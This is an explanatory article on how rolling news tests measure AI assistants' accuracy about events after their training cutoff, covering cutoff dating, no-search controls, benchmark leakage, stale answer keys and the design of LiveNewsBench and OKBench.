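# Measuring how accurately AI assistants answer questions about news from after their training

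## What a rolling news test measures and why fixed tests wear out

A rolling news test measures how accurately an AI assistant answers questions about recent events. The people who run it write questions about the past week's or month's news, put them to one or more assistants and compare the replies with a list of correct answers. Then they retire those questions and write new ones about newer events. A question set that is replaced this way is called a rolling evaluation set. Constantly replacing the questions takes money and effort, but researchers do it because a fixed set becomes less useful as newer AI systems learn its answers in training and some of the answers stop being true.

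The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a yearly survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, reports that 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call it their main source. Weekly use ranges from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use at 4% in the United Kingdom, the lowest in the survey, and 14% in South Korea, and reports no growth over the year in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. These figures cover separate products such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, but not the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results.

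Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story and 35% ask for the latest news. And 42% say they always or often click through to the original report. The rest usually read only the chatbot's answer, so its accuracy matters.

### Models, assistants and the training cutoff

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write replies. Its training cutoff is the date after which that text includes little or no material. Developers seldom move this date forward in a model they have already released. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that further training of a large model is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model's knowledge therefore becomes more outdated every day until a successor replaces it.

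Their example of the harm is a question that does not look like it is about news. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, laxer American standards. The European Union had set its limit at exactly that level in February 2024, some months after the model's likely cutoff of October 2023, and the model did not indicate that its answer might be out of date.

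An assistant is the product people use, which consists of a language model and its search tools, instructions and filters. To answer a question about this morning's news, the model has to start a search, write a query, choose among the results, sometimes open pages, and write an answer that fits what it found. It may skip the search because nothing in the question looks time-bound, as with the blood-lead question, or it may search and find only part of the relevant information.

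An assistant's score therefore mixes memory with search. Testers separate the two with a no-search control, in which they put the same questions to the same model with web search switched off. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) did this with 200 questions about events of November and December 2025. With search off, GPT-5.2 got 21.5% right and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking got 10.0%. With search on, using the researchers' own search program, GPT-5.2 rose to 74.0% and DeepSeek to 84.5%. The ranking reversed, so a model's score without search is a poor guide to the accuracy of the assistant that a company builds around it.

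### From question to score

To create a rolling news test, a person or, increasingly, a language model reads fresh news reports and writes questions that each have one short, checkable answer. The testers record each answer in an answer key, with the date they finalized it. They then apply the time split, which counts a question as news for a model only if the event happened after that model's training cutoff. Then they put the questions to the system and save each reply with its time.

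A grader, either a person or another language model, compares the reply with the answer key. The grading delay, which is the time between reply and grading, matters while a story is still developing because the right answer can change during that time. Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by the number of questions.

Testers also have to decide what text to give the system. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the questions in *OKBench* with no supporting text, then with the article each question came from, then with whatever articles a search program found. Comparing the results helps to locate a fault. If a model fails even when given the right article, the problem is in how it reads. If it succeeds with that article but fails when it depends on search, the search is the more likely cause.

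### How a fixed test wears out

The most obvious reason fixed tests wear out is that newer models train on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues' test asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 has to search for the name. Once models have a cutoff in late 2025, they can answer from their training, so the question no longer tests search. Models can already answer most questions in two popular fixed sets of factual questions this way. Zhang and colleagues note that, without internet access, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 82.9% of TriviaQA correctly.

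Worse, the test itself can end up in the training text. This is one form of leakage, which is any route by which the tested system gets answers it is assumed not to have. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Developers scrape the web and pick up the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Similar questions turn up in the sets that developers use for later rounds of training. Some developers also add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases. Even access-controlled tests may end up in training data when developers pool data or train one model on another's output, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

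The most recent evidence, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), covers 20 tests. It reports that some base models, meaning models that have completed only the first and longest stage of training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. The change in ranking is more damaging than the lower scores, because a leaked test would still rank models correctly if leakage raised every score by the same amount.

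Meanwhile the answer key goes stale. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a 2023 test called SelfAware, whose key has China as the most populated country in the world. The answer is now India, so a model that gets it right loses the point. To see how common this is, they picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests and compared three things for each: the key's answer *y*, the answer *y\** that was true on 19 July 2025, and the model's answer *ŷ*. They defined two rates:

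- The drift score is the share of these questions where *y* ≠ *y\**, so that the key is out of date.
- The misleading rate is the share where *ŷ* = *y\** but *ŷ* ≠ *y*, so that the model is right and the key marks it wrong.

Drift ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ, both from 2019. The misleading rate for the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini was between 17% and 24% on all five tests.

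Those numbers are rough. The researchers found the present-day answers by automated web search. When a sample was checked by hand, about 90% of the answers were judged faithful to the pages the search had found, but those pages could themselves be wrong. The BoolQ figure in particular looks too high, because its questions are yes-or-no and random guesses would disagree with the answer key only half the time. Still, even the lowest drift score means that about one in four time-sensitive answers was out of date.

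Leakage and old news raise a score, while an outdated answer key lowers it, so a tester who knows only that a test is old cannot tell whether its scores are too high or too low. An outdated key probably hurts the scores of assistants with search more than those of the models without search that Jiang and colleagues tested, because a good search finds the current answer, which may not match the key.

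Replacing the questions deals with both problems but creates another, because this month's questions may be harder than last month's. *NeoQA* (2025) tested models on news-quiz questions from 2022 to 2024 and found that they did worse on the newer ones. The paper attributes this mainly to models recalling less about newer events, but acknowledges that differences between the questions may have contributed.

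### Three ways to test on the news

Many rolling tests use questions about events that reporters have just covered. The answers are already on the web, so these tests measure whether an assistant can find them and read them correctly. LiveNewsBench is one such test, with a new set of questions planned for every quarter.

Forecasting tests, such as FutureX and ForecastBench, ask about events before they happen. "Will the central bank cut its rate on Thursday?" has no correct answer on Monday, so none can leak. Once the outcome is known, the testers decide the correct answer (a step known as resolution) and grade the responses. Systems often state a probability, and a common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Li and colleagues left forecasting out of OKBench because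 there is often no collection of documents that holds the answer, which makes forecasting a bad test of search. Some researchers avoid the wait with a backtest, which asks about past events as if they had not yet happened, but this makes leakage possible again.

In a live audit, human judges ask publicly available AI products about current affairs and assess the whole reply, including its sources. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published one in October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of replies had at least one significant issue, 31% had sourcing problems and 20% had accuracy problems. A reply with every fact right but a bad citation can fail an audit and still pass a test that compares short answers with a key, so the 45% is not an error rate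 and is not comparable with the 84.5% from LiveNewsBench.

### History, 2022 to 2023

Before 2022, researchers usually tested question answering against a frozen snapshot of knowledge such as a copy of Wikipedia. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) replaced the snapshot with about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020, and gave every article and question a date. The team sorted the test questions into the four quarters of 2020, and a system could use only articles published up to the end of that quarter. About half the questions concerned the month before they were asked and the rest went back as far as 2007, which let the team check whether a model that learned new facts lost old ones. But StreamingQA is still a fixed dataset that ends in December 2020, years before the training cutoff of any assistant on sale today.

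*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions at 3 a.m. GMT every Saturday, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and accepted entries until the next batch appeared. Earlier test makers wrote their questions and answers once and did not update them. In the year to 2 June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3 (version text-davinci-002) chose the right option 66.5% of the time with Google results and 44.9% without. The lower score partly reflects guessing and the roughly 12% of questions that needed no recent information, such as where a baseball player who had just hit a home run was born.

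The quiz was easy for people who could look things up, and the researchers got 96.7% on a sample of 300 questions using Google. The weekly questions seem to have stopped, since *NeoQA* dates the set from 16 June 2022 to 12 January 2024 and its researchers had to collect 660 later questions themselves. AIMS's *RealTime QA* page, part of a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, now labels the set "saturated", which generally means that the best systems score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart.

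As a compromise, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, kept the same questions and updated the answers. Their set, FreshQA, has 600 questions. Some answers almost never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year, such as the title of Brad Pitt's latest film. The rest of the questions have a false premise, such as a request for the text of Donald Trump's first tweet of 2022, when he posted none. Each question has a date for its next review, and the team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

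On 26 April 2023, none of the models tested on FreshQA, all without search, scored above 32.0% under strict marking, which gives no credit to a reply with any false detail, or above 46.4% under lenient marking. The maintainers released a new version most weeks from February 2024 to 6 May 2025, according to a copy of the project's page saved that month by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But updating the answers leaves the questions just as old, and models from late 2025 answer more than half of FreshQA correctly with search switched off.

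### One question from start to finish

Imagine a town called Port Ellery, whose eleven-member council votes 7 to 4 on the evening of 1 December 2026 to close the public ferry. The next morning a question writer reads the local paper's report and drafts "How many councillors voted to close the ferry?" The council may have voted on this before and may do so again, so the writer adds the name of the town and the date of the vote. The writer then enters "7, fixed 2 December 2026, 9 a.m." in the answer key.

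The assistant under test runs on a model with a training cutoff in the spring of 2026, and the question passes the time split. With search off, the model replies that it has no information about the vote. The testers hope for this result because it suggests that the model will not answer from memory. A guess would have had a fair chance of being right, because a majority on a council of eleven can only be a number from 6 to 11.

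At 11 a.m. the testers switch search on and ask again. The search returns the report of the vote and a preview from Monday, in which one councillor predicted six votes for closure. The assistant answers "six", and the grader marks this wrong against the key. The testers then paste in the correct report and repeat the question. This time the assistant answers "seven", so the error came from how it handled the search results, not from how it reads a plain article. If the assistant gets 163 of the round's 200 questions right, its accuracy is 81.5%.

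In a forecasting test, the assistant would have answered this question a week earlier: "Will Port Ellery's council vote by 31 December 2026 to close the ferry?" If it had given a probability of 0.7, the council's vote to close the ferry would have added (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors used to calculate its Brier score. In a live audit, a journalist would have asked what a resident might ask, "What's happening with the ferry?", and marked the reply down once for the wrong count and again for citing Monday's preview as a report of the vote.

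By the autumn of 2027 the question is useless, because new models have trained on text that includes the report and they answer "seven" with search off. The answer key for another question from the same batch, "Does Port Ellery have a public ferry?", still lists "no", although the council changed its mind in March and the boats are now running. A rolling set would have dropped both questions by the spring.

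## Making sure a question is newer than the model's training

To apply the time split, a tester needs the last date that a model's training text could cover. Developers usually publish a cutoff, but it can mean either of two dates, which can be months apart. Dropping every question about an event before the published cutoff may therefore not be enough.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two cutoff dates in its technical documentation. The training data cutoff is when the training text ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the two dates are five months apart for two models and the same for a third. An Anthropic help page for ordinary users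 gives only the July 2025 date for Sonnet 4.5.

A tester who used the January date would treat a question about an April 2025 event as newer than Sonnet 4.5's training, even though the training text might include reports of that event. Using the later date to separate old questions from new ones avoids this error.

It is easy to pick the wrong cutoff date. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial assistants on same-day BBC news and listed Sonnet 4.5's cutoff as January 2025. They noticed that Claude's published instructions gave the beginning of August 2025, but treated this as a product convention rather than evidence of later training. Anthropic's July date suggests that the training did run later. The study's questions came from February 2026, after all of these dates, so the discrepancy did not matter, but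 it would have in a test on news from spring 2025.

### Why knowledge does not end on a single day

A model usually knows less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier ones. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so text collected in July contains far more about January than about June.

*Dated Data* (2024) uses the term effective cutoff for the date when a model's knowledge of a source, such as Wikipedia, actually ends. For many models, especially newer ones, this date was very different from the reported cutoff. The paper attributes the difference to two problems with training text. Developers try to remove duplicate pages but miss some, which can leave several old versions of an article alongside the current one. New collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, also include a lot of old material.

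Prominence also matters, because a model's training may cover an event's main facts but not its details. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and its wards and communes from 10,035 to 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models without search about the change. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into one with a different name, but they named the right new ward far less often.

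A model can also acquire newer facts after the main stage of training. Developers train it further, sometimes on more recent text, and they can write facts into its instructions. The instructions Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in August, include a notice about two other Claude models. Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events fall after Opus 5's training data cutoff. An assistant with those instructions could answer a question about the suspension correctly even with search switched off.

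Some events are public knowledge before they happen. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the provincial merger on 12 June 2025, almost three weeks before it took effect on 1 July. A model whose training text ended between those dates could have learned the new number of provinces from that text, but a question about the number on 1 July would still be classed as newer than its training. The relevant date is therefore the day the answer first became public, which may be earlier or later than the event.

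### How LLMLagBench finds the drop

Pęzik and colleagues estimate a model's training cutoff from its answers instead of relying on published dates. They ask about events from every week since January 2021 and look for the point where the answers get worse.

They started with about 80,000 news items and grouped items about the same story on the same day. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from these stories. People then checked every draft and kept 1,713, about seven for each week.

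Most of the rejected questions were too easy to answer without having read the news report. "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" can be answered without any news, and the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral was public beforehand. The checkers also rejected a question based on a February 2022 report that Volodymyr Zelensky had voiced Paddington Bear in Ukrainian, which he did before he became president. They accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census (apparently holding a séance). The fact is a century old, but the census records were closed until January 2022.

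The team asked each model all 1,713 questions and told it to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the answer key. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team counted refusals separately.

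The last step is to put the scores in order of event date and find where the average falls. The team used an algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into stretches with different averages. In its usual form for this task, it looks for the division that minimizes

sum of (score − average of its stretch)² + β × (number of breaks)

where β is a penalty that keeps the algorithm from adding a break for every small wobble. Suppose that eight questions in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared differences add up to 6. With a break after the fourth question, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the sum falls to 1.5. The break saves 4.5, so it is worth having if β is smaller than that.

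This method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models available only through a company's servers. The method in *Dated Data* needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which limits it to open models.

### Where the estimates and the stated dates differ

Pęzik and colleagues published estimates of the training cutoffs of more than 30 models in November 2025. They also asked each model for its cutoff. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the disagreements between the estimates and the models' answers are still useful.

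| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
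| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is a poor method. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the one its developer stated. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 when the questions reached September 2023, ten months before the developer's date, so it had learned little about the last part of the period its training supposedly covered.

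Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The researchers suggest that its main training text ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text. That may be right, but in their results at least eleven models from nine companies show a first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage together. Perhaps the questions became harder then, or there was less web text from that point on for all developers to use. Grok-4 still averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, so the questions remained answerable.

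A model may also refuse questions about events that its training data covers, because developers often train models to decline questions about events after a certain date. Guesses and grading errors can have the opposite effect, raising a model's score on events that its training data doesn't cover. A model asked which player won a tennis match will be right half the time by guessing. Asked when George Foreman died (21 March 2025), a model might reply that he is still alive, and the grader might give it full marks because the answer seems sensible. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which was too few to hide the drop in accuracy.

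The larger problem for a time split is that LLMLagBench estimates the *earliest* probable cutoff, where dependable knowledge ends, while a tester needs the latest date from which any training text could have come. Someone who used September 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B would treat events of early 2024 as newer than its training, although OpenAI's training text ran to July. An estimate is more useful when it falls after the stated cutoff, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which seems to contain some information about events up to seven months past its official date. In that case the tester should use a later date.

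### Switching search off

The no-search control tests the dates directly. If the questions really are new to a model, it should do badly on them without search. Zhang and colleagues compared their own LiveNewsBench questions with FreshQA, whose maintainers update only the answers. These are the percentages of correct answers with no internet access:

| Model | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA | FreshQA, fast-changing answers only |
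|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 65.7 | 34.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 63.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 70.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without thinking | 12.0 | 55.3 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 61.0 | 40.9 |

The gap between 10–21.5% and 55–74% is partly to be expected, because a model should be able to answer the FreshQA questions whose answers hardly ever change. The last column is a fairer comparison, and even there every model scored at least twice as high as on LiveNewsBench.

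A low score does not prove that questions are new, though, because they may simply be hard. The researchers also tested Kimi K2 Thinking on SealQA-Hard, another fixed set of questions. It scored 10.9% on the fast-changing questions there, lower than its 14.0% on LiveNewsBench. LiveNewsBench questions require facts from several articles, so difficulty is probably part of the reason models rarely answer them correctly from memory.

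The control can also miss knowledge that a model has. At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested got at least half of the new provinces right when the question mentioned Vietnam's reform. But when the question didn't mention it and just asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 mostly gave the old province, and gave only the new one at most 11% of the time. Starting the question with a date after the reform raised the share of correct answers, in some cases to 100%. Putting today's date in the model's general instructions helped much less. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

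A tester should put the date in the question, whether or not the model can search. This matters most for facts that replace older ones, such as who holds an office, because a question about a new event has no earlier answer for the model to give instead.

### Correcting for guesses

Suzgun and colleagues ran the same control on their BBC questions for the United States and Canada, which had five options each and were collected at 25 a day for 14 days in February 2026. With search, the assistants got 89% to 97% right. Without it, they still got 51% to 61% right, about 57% on average.

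These events took place more than a year after every assistant's stated training cutoff. If the later July 2025 date is used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap for that model is still about seven months. Memory of the events therefore cannot explain why more than half of the answers were right.

Luck explains some of it. Suppose that an assistant knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks one of the five options at random for the rest. Its expected accuracy *p* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

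*k* = (*p* − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

With *p* = 0.57, this is 0.37/0.8 = 0.4625, or about 46%. The range of 51% to 61% becomes roughly 39% to 51%.

The correction assumes that an assistant either knows the answer or finds all five options equally likely, which is rarely true of real options. One question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, and GPT-5 rejected the option of 355,678 per 100,000 residents because there cannot be more licence holders than people. If an assistant could rule out two options every time it did not know the answer, the correction would use 1/3 instead of 1/5, and 57% would shrink to about 36%. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect. The question writer was told to include near-miss numbers and statements attributed to the wrong person. If an assistant picks these often enough to do worse than chance when it does not know the answer, the true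 figure is above 46%.

Whatever the exact number, "knows" here includes anything better than a blind guess, and it includes old facts. Some of the BBC questions asked for background from a new article, such as which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, or how many viewers *Dawson's Creek*, which ended in 2003, averaged over its run. The articles appeared in February 2026, but the answers were available years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues' checkers would have rejected such questions, as they did the one about Paddington Bear.

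### Inference or memory

One LiveNewsBench question asks which American agency struck a Venezuelan dock where smugglers allegedly loaded drugs onto boats. Many leading models, including GPT-5.2, correctly answered the CIA without search. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed the correct offline answers and attributed this one to inference from the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad. GPT-5.2's stated cutoff is the end of August 2025, before the strike, which supports their reading.

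A score doesn't show whether a model inferred an answer or remembered it. One way to tell is to ask a much older model the same question. If a model from 2023 also answers "the CIA", the answer is easy to guess. Questions about surprising events make it easier to distinguish memory from inference. If the Coast Guard had carried out the strike, a model that had read the report would have answered correctly, while one reasoning from history would not. If a model does well without search on outcomes that few people expected, the tester should suspect that its training text is newer than the stated cutoff.

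A test of search is still valid when an assistant can infer some of the answers, but the score means something different. An assistant may search, find nothing useful and still answer "the CIA", so some of its correct answers with search would have been correct without it. The share of questions that needed search is at least the difference between the scores with and without search. On the BBC questions about North America, this difference was 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4. But a small difference can also mean that search worked badly. On the Hindi questions, GPT-5 gained only about 15 points, partly because it scored just 75% with search on.

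### What a time split guarantees

If an answer first became public after the last date of a model's training text, the model cannot have memorized it in training. A time split guarantees only this, and only if both dates are right. For a downloadable model, testers can use the release date as the cutoff, because nobody can have trained that copy on later events. A company can update a model on its own servers without changing its name, so testers of commercial assistants have to repeat the no-search control in every round.

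Even with a time split, a model can answer some questions correctly without search. GPT-5.2 did so on about one in five LiveNewsBench questions, although they were written to be hard to guess. A time split also does not prevent leaks through search, which are a particular problem for backtests.

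## Turning each week's news into questions

A time split needs a steady supply of questions about events that the newest models have not trained on. RealTime QA took its questions from weekly news quizzes, which limited how many it could offer. LiveNewsBench and OKBench instead use language models to write questions from news reports. This is cheap and yields hundreds or thousands of questions, but the models writing them can introduce their own errors and biases.

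### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

Zhang and colleagues start with Wikipedia's current events pages, where volunteer editors summarize each day's major news in a sentence or two. The rest of the process runs in this order:

1. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query. A summary about teachers and students protesting over pay in Hungary becomes "Hungary inflation protest".
2. A search engine, Brave, looks for reports from a fixed list of about 100 outlets. It covers a 14-day window, from 3 days before the event to 11 days after. The team adds the news articles that Wikipedia's editors cited.
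3. GPT-4.1 discards articles about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.
4. GPT-5.1 Thinking reads these articles, drafts several questions with answers and picks the best. It can also skip the event, and its instructions tell it to do so rather than write a weak question.
5. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. The question survives only if the two answers match.
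6. GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded copy of the rules and discards it if it breaks any of them.

GPT-5.1 checks its own answers, which is questionable because a model that misreads an article once may misread it again. The team chose this approach because other models often failed to find the correct answer, so using them as checkers would have thrown out many of the hardest questions.

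The check also cannot reveal a second valid answer elsewhere on the web, because the model sees only the articles the question came from. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of long web searches, uses a better method to catch these. It has several search agents of different abilities try each question independently, and drops the question if any agent finds another answer that fits.

The LiveNewsBench release that Zhang and colleagues describe has over 600 questions about events from May to September 2025, 170 about October, and 340 about November and December. The November and December questions are for testing, and the older ones are for developers to train search models and check their progress. The release cost about $700, or roughly 63 cents a question. The team promised a new release every quarter, with human-reviewed questions for at least two years if enough people used them.

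### What human review caught

One of the researchers read questions that had passed both automatic checks and accepted or rejected each one, without editing any, until they had accepted 200. This reviewer rejected about 15%. A language-technology researcher from outside the project then judged 100 questions, rejected 19% and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%.

Two people who each reject few questions will agree on most of them by chance, so 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the first reviewer rejected 15 of those 100 questions, both must have rejected 13, the second reviewer alone 6 and the first alone 2. They agreed on only 13 of the 21 questions that either rejected. The second reviewer would also have removed 6 of the 85 questions that the first accepted, or about 7%.

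The team tested whether human review changes the results by comparing six models' scores on all 340 test questions with their scores on the 200 reviewed ones. GPT-4.1 scored 3.4 points lower on the full set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.1 points higher, and the other models' differences fell in between. The ranking stayed the same, and the team concluded that skipping human review does little harm.

But the comparison understates the difference because the 340 questions include the 200 reviewed ones. If each model did equally well on those 200 both times, the gap between the reviewed questions and the other 140 is about 2.4 times as large, ranging from 8 points lower to 12 points higher depending on the model. On those 140 alone, Gemini 3 Pro would have overtaken GPT-5.2, with about 73% against about 69%.

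Some of this may be luck. Gemini's score on the reviewed set also varied with the number of searches allowed, from 70.0% with three to 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, so its results seem unstable regardless of question quality. Unreviewed questions are probably good enough to tell a strong system from a weak one, but testers shouldn't use them to rank systems only a few points apart.

### OKBench, a new test on demand

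Li and colleagues built OKBench to produce many questions quickly and let anyone run it. The program collects articles published in the past 24 hours by 29 outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions with four options each about every article, then checks them for unclear dates, vague names and references to "the article".

A run typically produces about 2,000 questions. The one on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350. Writing them cost $2.48 and checking them cost $1.73, which together come to less than a fifth of a cent per question. The paper gives 2,350 as both the number of drafts and the size of the finished set, so it is unclear how many questions the check removes.

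Anyone can make a set, so two testers who work on the same day will have different questions. Each set therefore carries a signature that records the model version, its settings, the time and a random code. Li and colleagues ask users to cite the signature and share the questions along with their results.

Four doctoral students judged 200 questions from 16 July 2025. They found that about 92% were clear but only 66% were also fresh, meaning that answering them required that day's news. The students applied the freshness standard very differently. One found 4 stale questions in a batch of 60, and another found 26.

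It can be hard to judge whether a question is fresh. Suppose a bill enters the Senate in May and its text is public, but reporters ignore it until the vote in July. For a time split, a question about the bill's details isn't fresh, because the answer was public in May.

The questions are also easier to guess than those in LiveNewsBench. GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, answered 60.0% of the March 2025 set correctly without an article or search, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. On LiveNewsBench, which is not multiple choice, the models tested without search answered 3.5% to 21.5% correctly.

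### Rules for a good question

The instructions for the two tests are mostly the same. A question has to make sense to someone who has not seen the source, so it can't use phrases such as "according to the CNN article", and it must name the ministry instead of saying "the ministry" if the writer knows which one it is. The question also needs a date. OKBench's writer uses "on" for something that happened that day and "as of" for a situation that may change.

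Each question should have one short answer, such as a name, a number or a place. LiveNewsBench's instructions include an example of a bad question, about the July 2025 ceasefire talks between Thailand and Cambodia. It asks which analyst suggested that Donald Trump's tariff threat had pushed Thailand to accept mediation. Other analysts may have suggested the same thing, so a correct reply might not match the answer key.

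The answer should also be hard to guess. Another bad example gives Chelsea's total prize money from the 2025 Club World Cup and the part it earned for the final, then asks for the rest, which anyone can work out by subtraction without searching. The instructions also rule out questions that a model could answer with knowledge from before April 2025. The team needs to move this date later as newer models appear.

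For example, reviewers rejected an OKBench question that asks when Pope Francis entered hospital "as of March 22, 2025" and offers three dates in February and one in March. "As of" makes no sense because the date of a past admission cannot change. Francis had also been in hospital in earlier years, so the question should specify which stay. A clearer version, with the answer 14 February, is "On what date in 2025 did Pope Francis enter hospital with a respiratory infection?"

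The wording is now fine, but the fact was already five weeks old on 22 March, and the writer has to find a newer one. Francis left hospital on 23 March, so a writer working the next day could ask for the date he left. The answer is short, final and hard to guess. Asking how many days the stay lasted would be worse, because the answer is 37 if one subtracts the dates and 38 if one counts both the first and last days. Asking for the name of the hospital, as another OKBench question does, is too easy because popes have long gone to the Gemelli in Rome.

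LiveNewsBench would still reject the repaired question because a single article answers it. When several articles are available, GPT-5.1 has to write a question that needs more than one of them. This makes the test harder but encourages questions that people are unlikely to ask. One question requires subtracting the number of defendants in the Gisèle Pelicot trial from the number of military personnel in the 2025 Bastille Day parade. Another requires adding the service games that Carlos Alcaraz lost at one US Open to the sets he played at another. Both are about events in the months set aside for training, and the human reviewers did not check the questions from those months.

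### When a model writes the test

GPT-5.1 wrote and checked every LiveNewsBench question, and its successor, GPT-5.2, was one of the models tested. If models do better on questions they wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 might also have an advantage because the two models are closely related.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this effect with seven models that wrote their own tests of maths and language understanding. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They then compared this ratio with the one from a test written by people:

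self-bias = (model's score / average score) on its own test − (model's score / average score) on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, and scores exactly the average on the human-written test. Its self-bias is then 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of this effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key is likely to repeat it when taking the test, and the grader then counts the mistake as correct. The choice of topics and the style of wording explained the rest.

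Wrong answers in the key should be rarer in a news test, where the model writing the questions can usually copy the answer from a report instead of working it out. Four people who answered 100 OKBench questions using the source articles chose the key's answer every time. LiveNewsBench is at greater risk of errors because some of its questions require arithmetic on figures from several articles.

Its results provide a rough check for bias. Wrong answers should be more common among the questions that no reviewer accepted, so if OpenAI's models shared GPT-5.1's mistakes, including those questions should have raised their scores. All three OpenAI models in the comparison did slightly worse on the full set, as did Kimi K2 Thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better. These differences show no sign of bias, but they are too small to rule it out.

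Using a model as the grader can add to the problem. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages for a translation test and grade all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first. This bias was larger when a model did both jobs than when it only wrote the passages.

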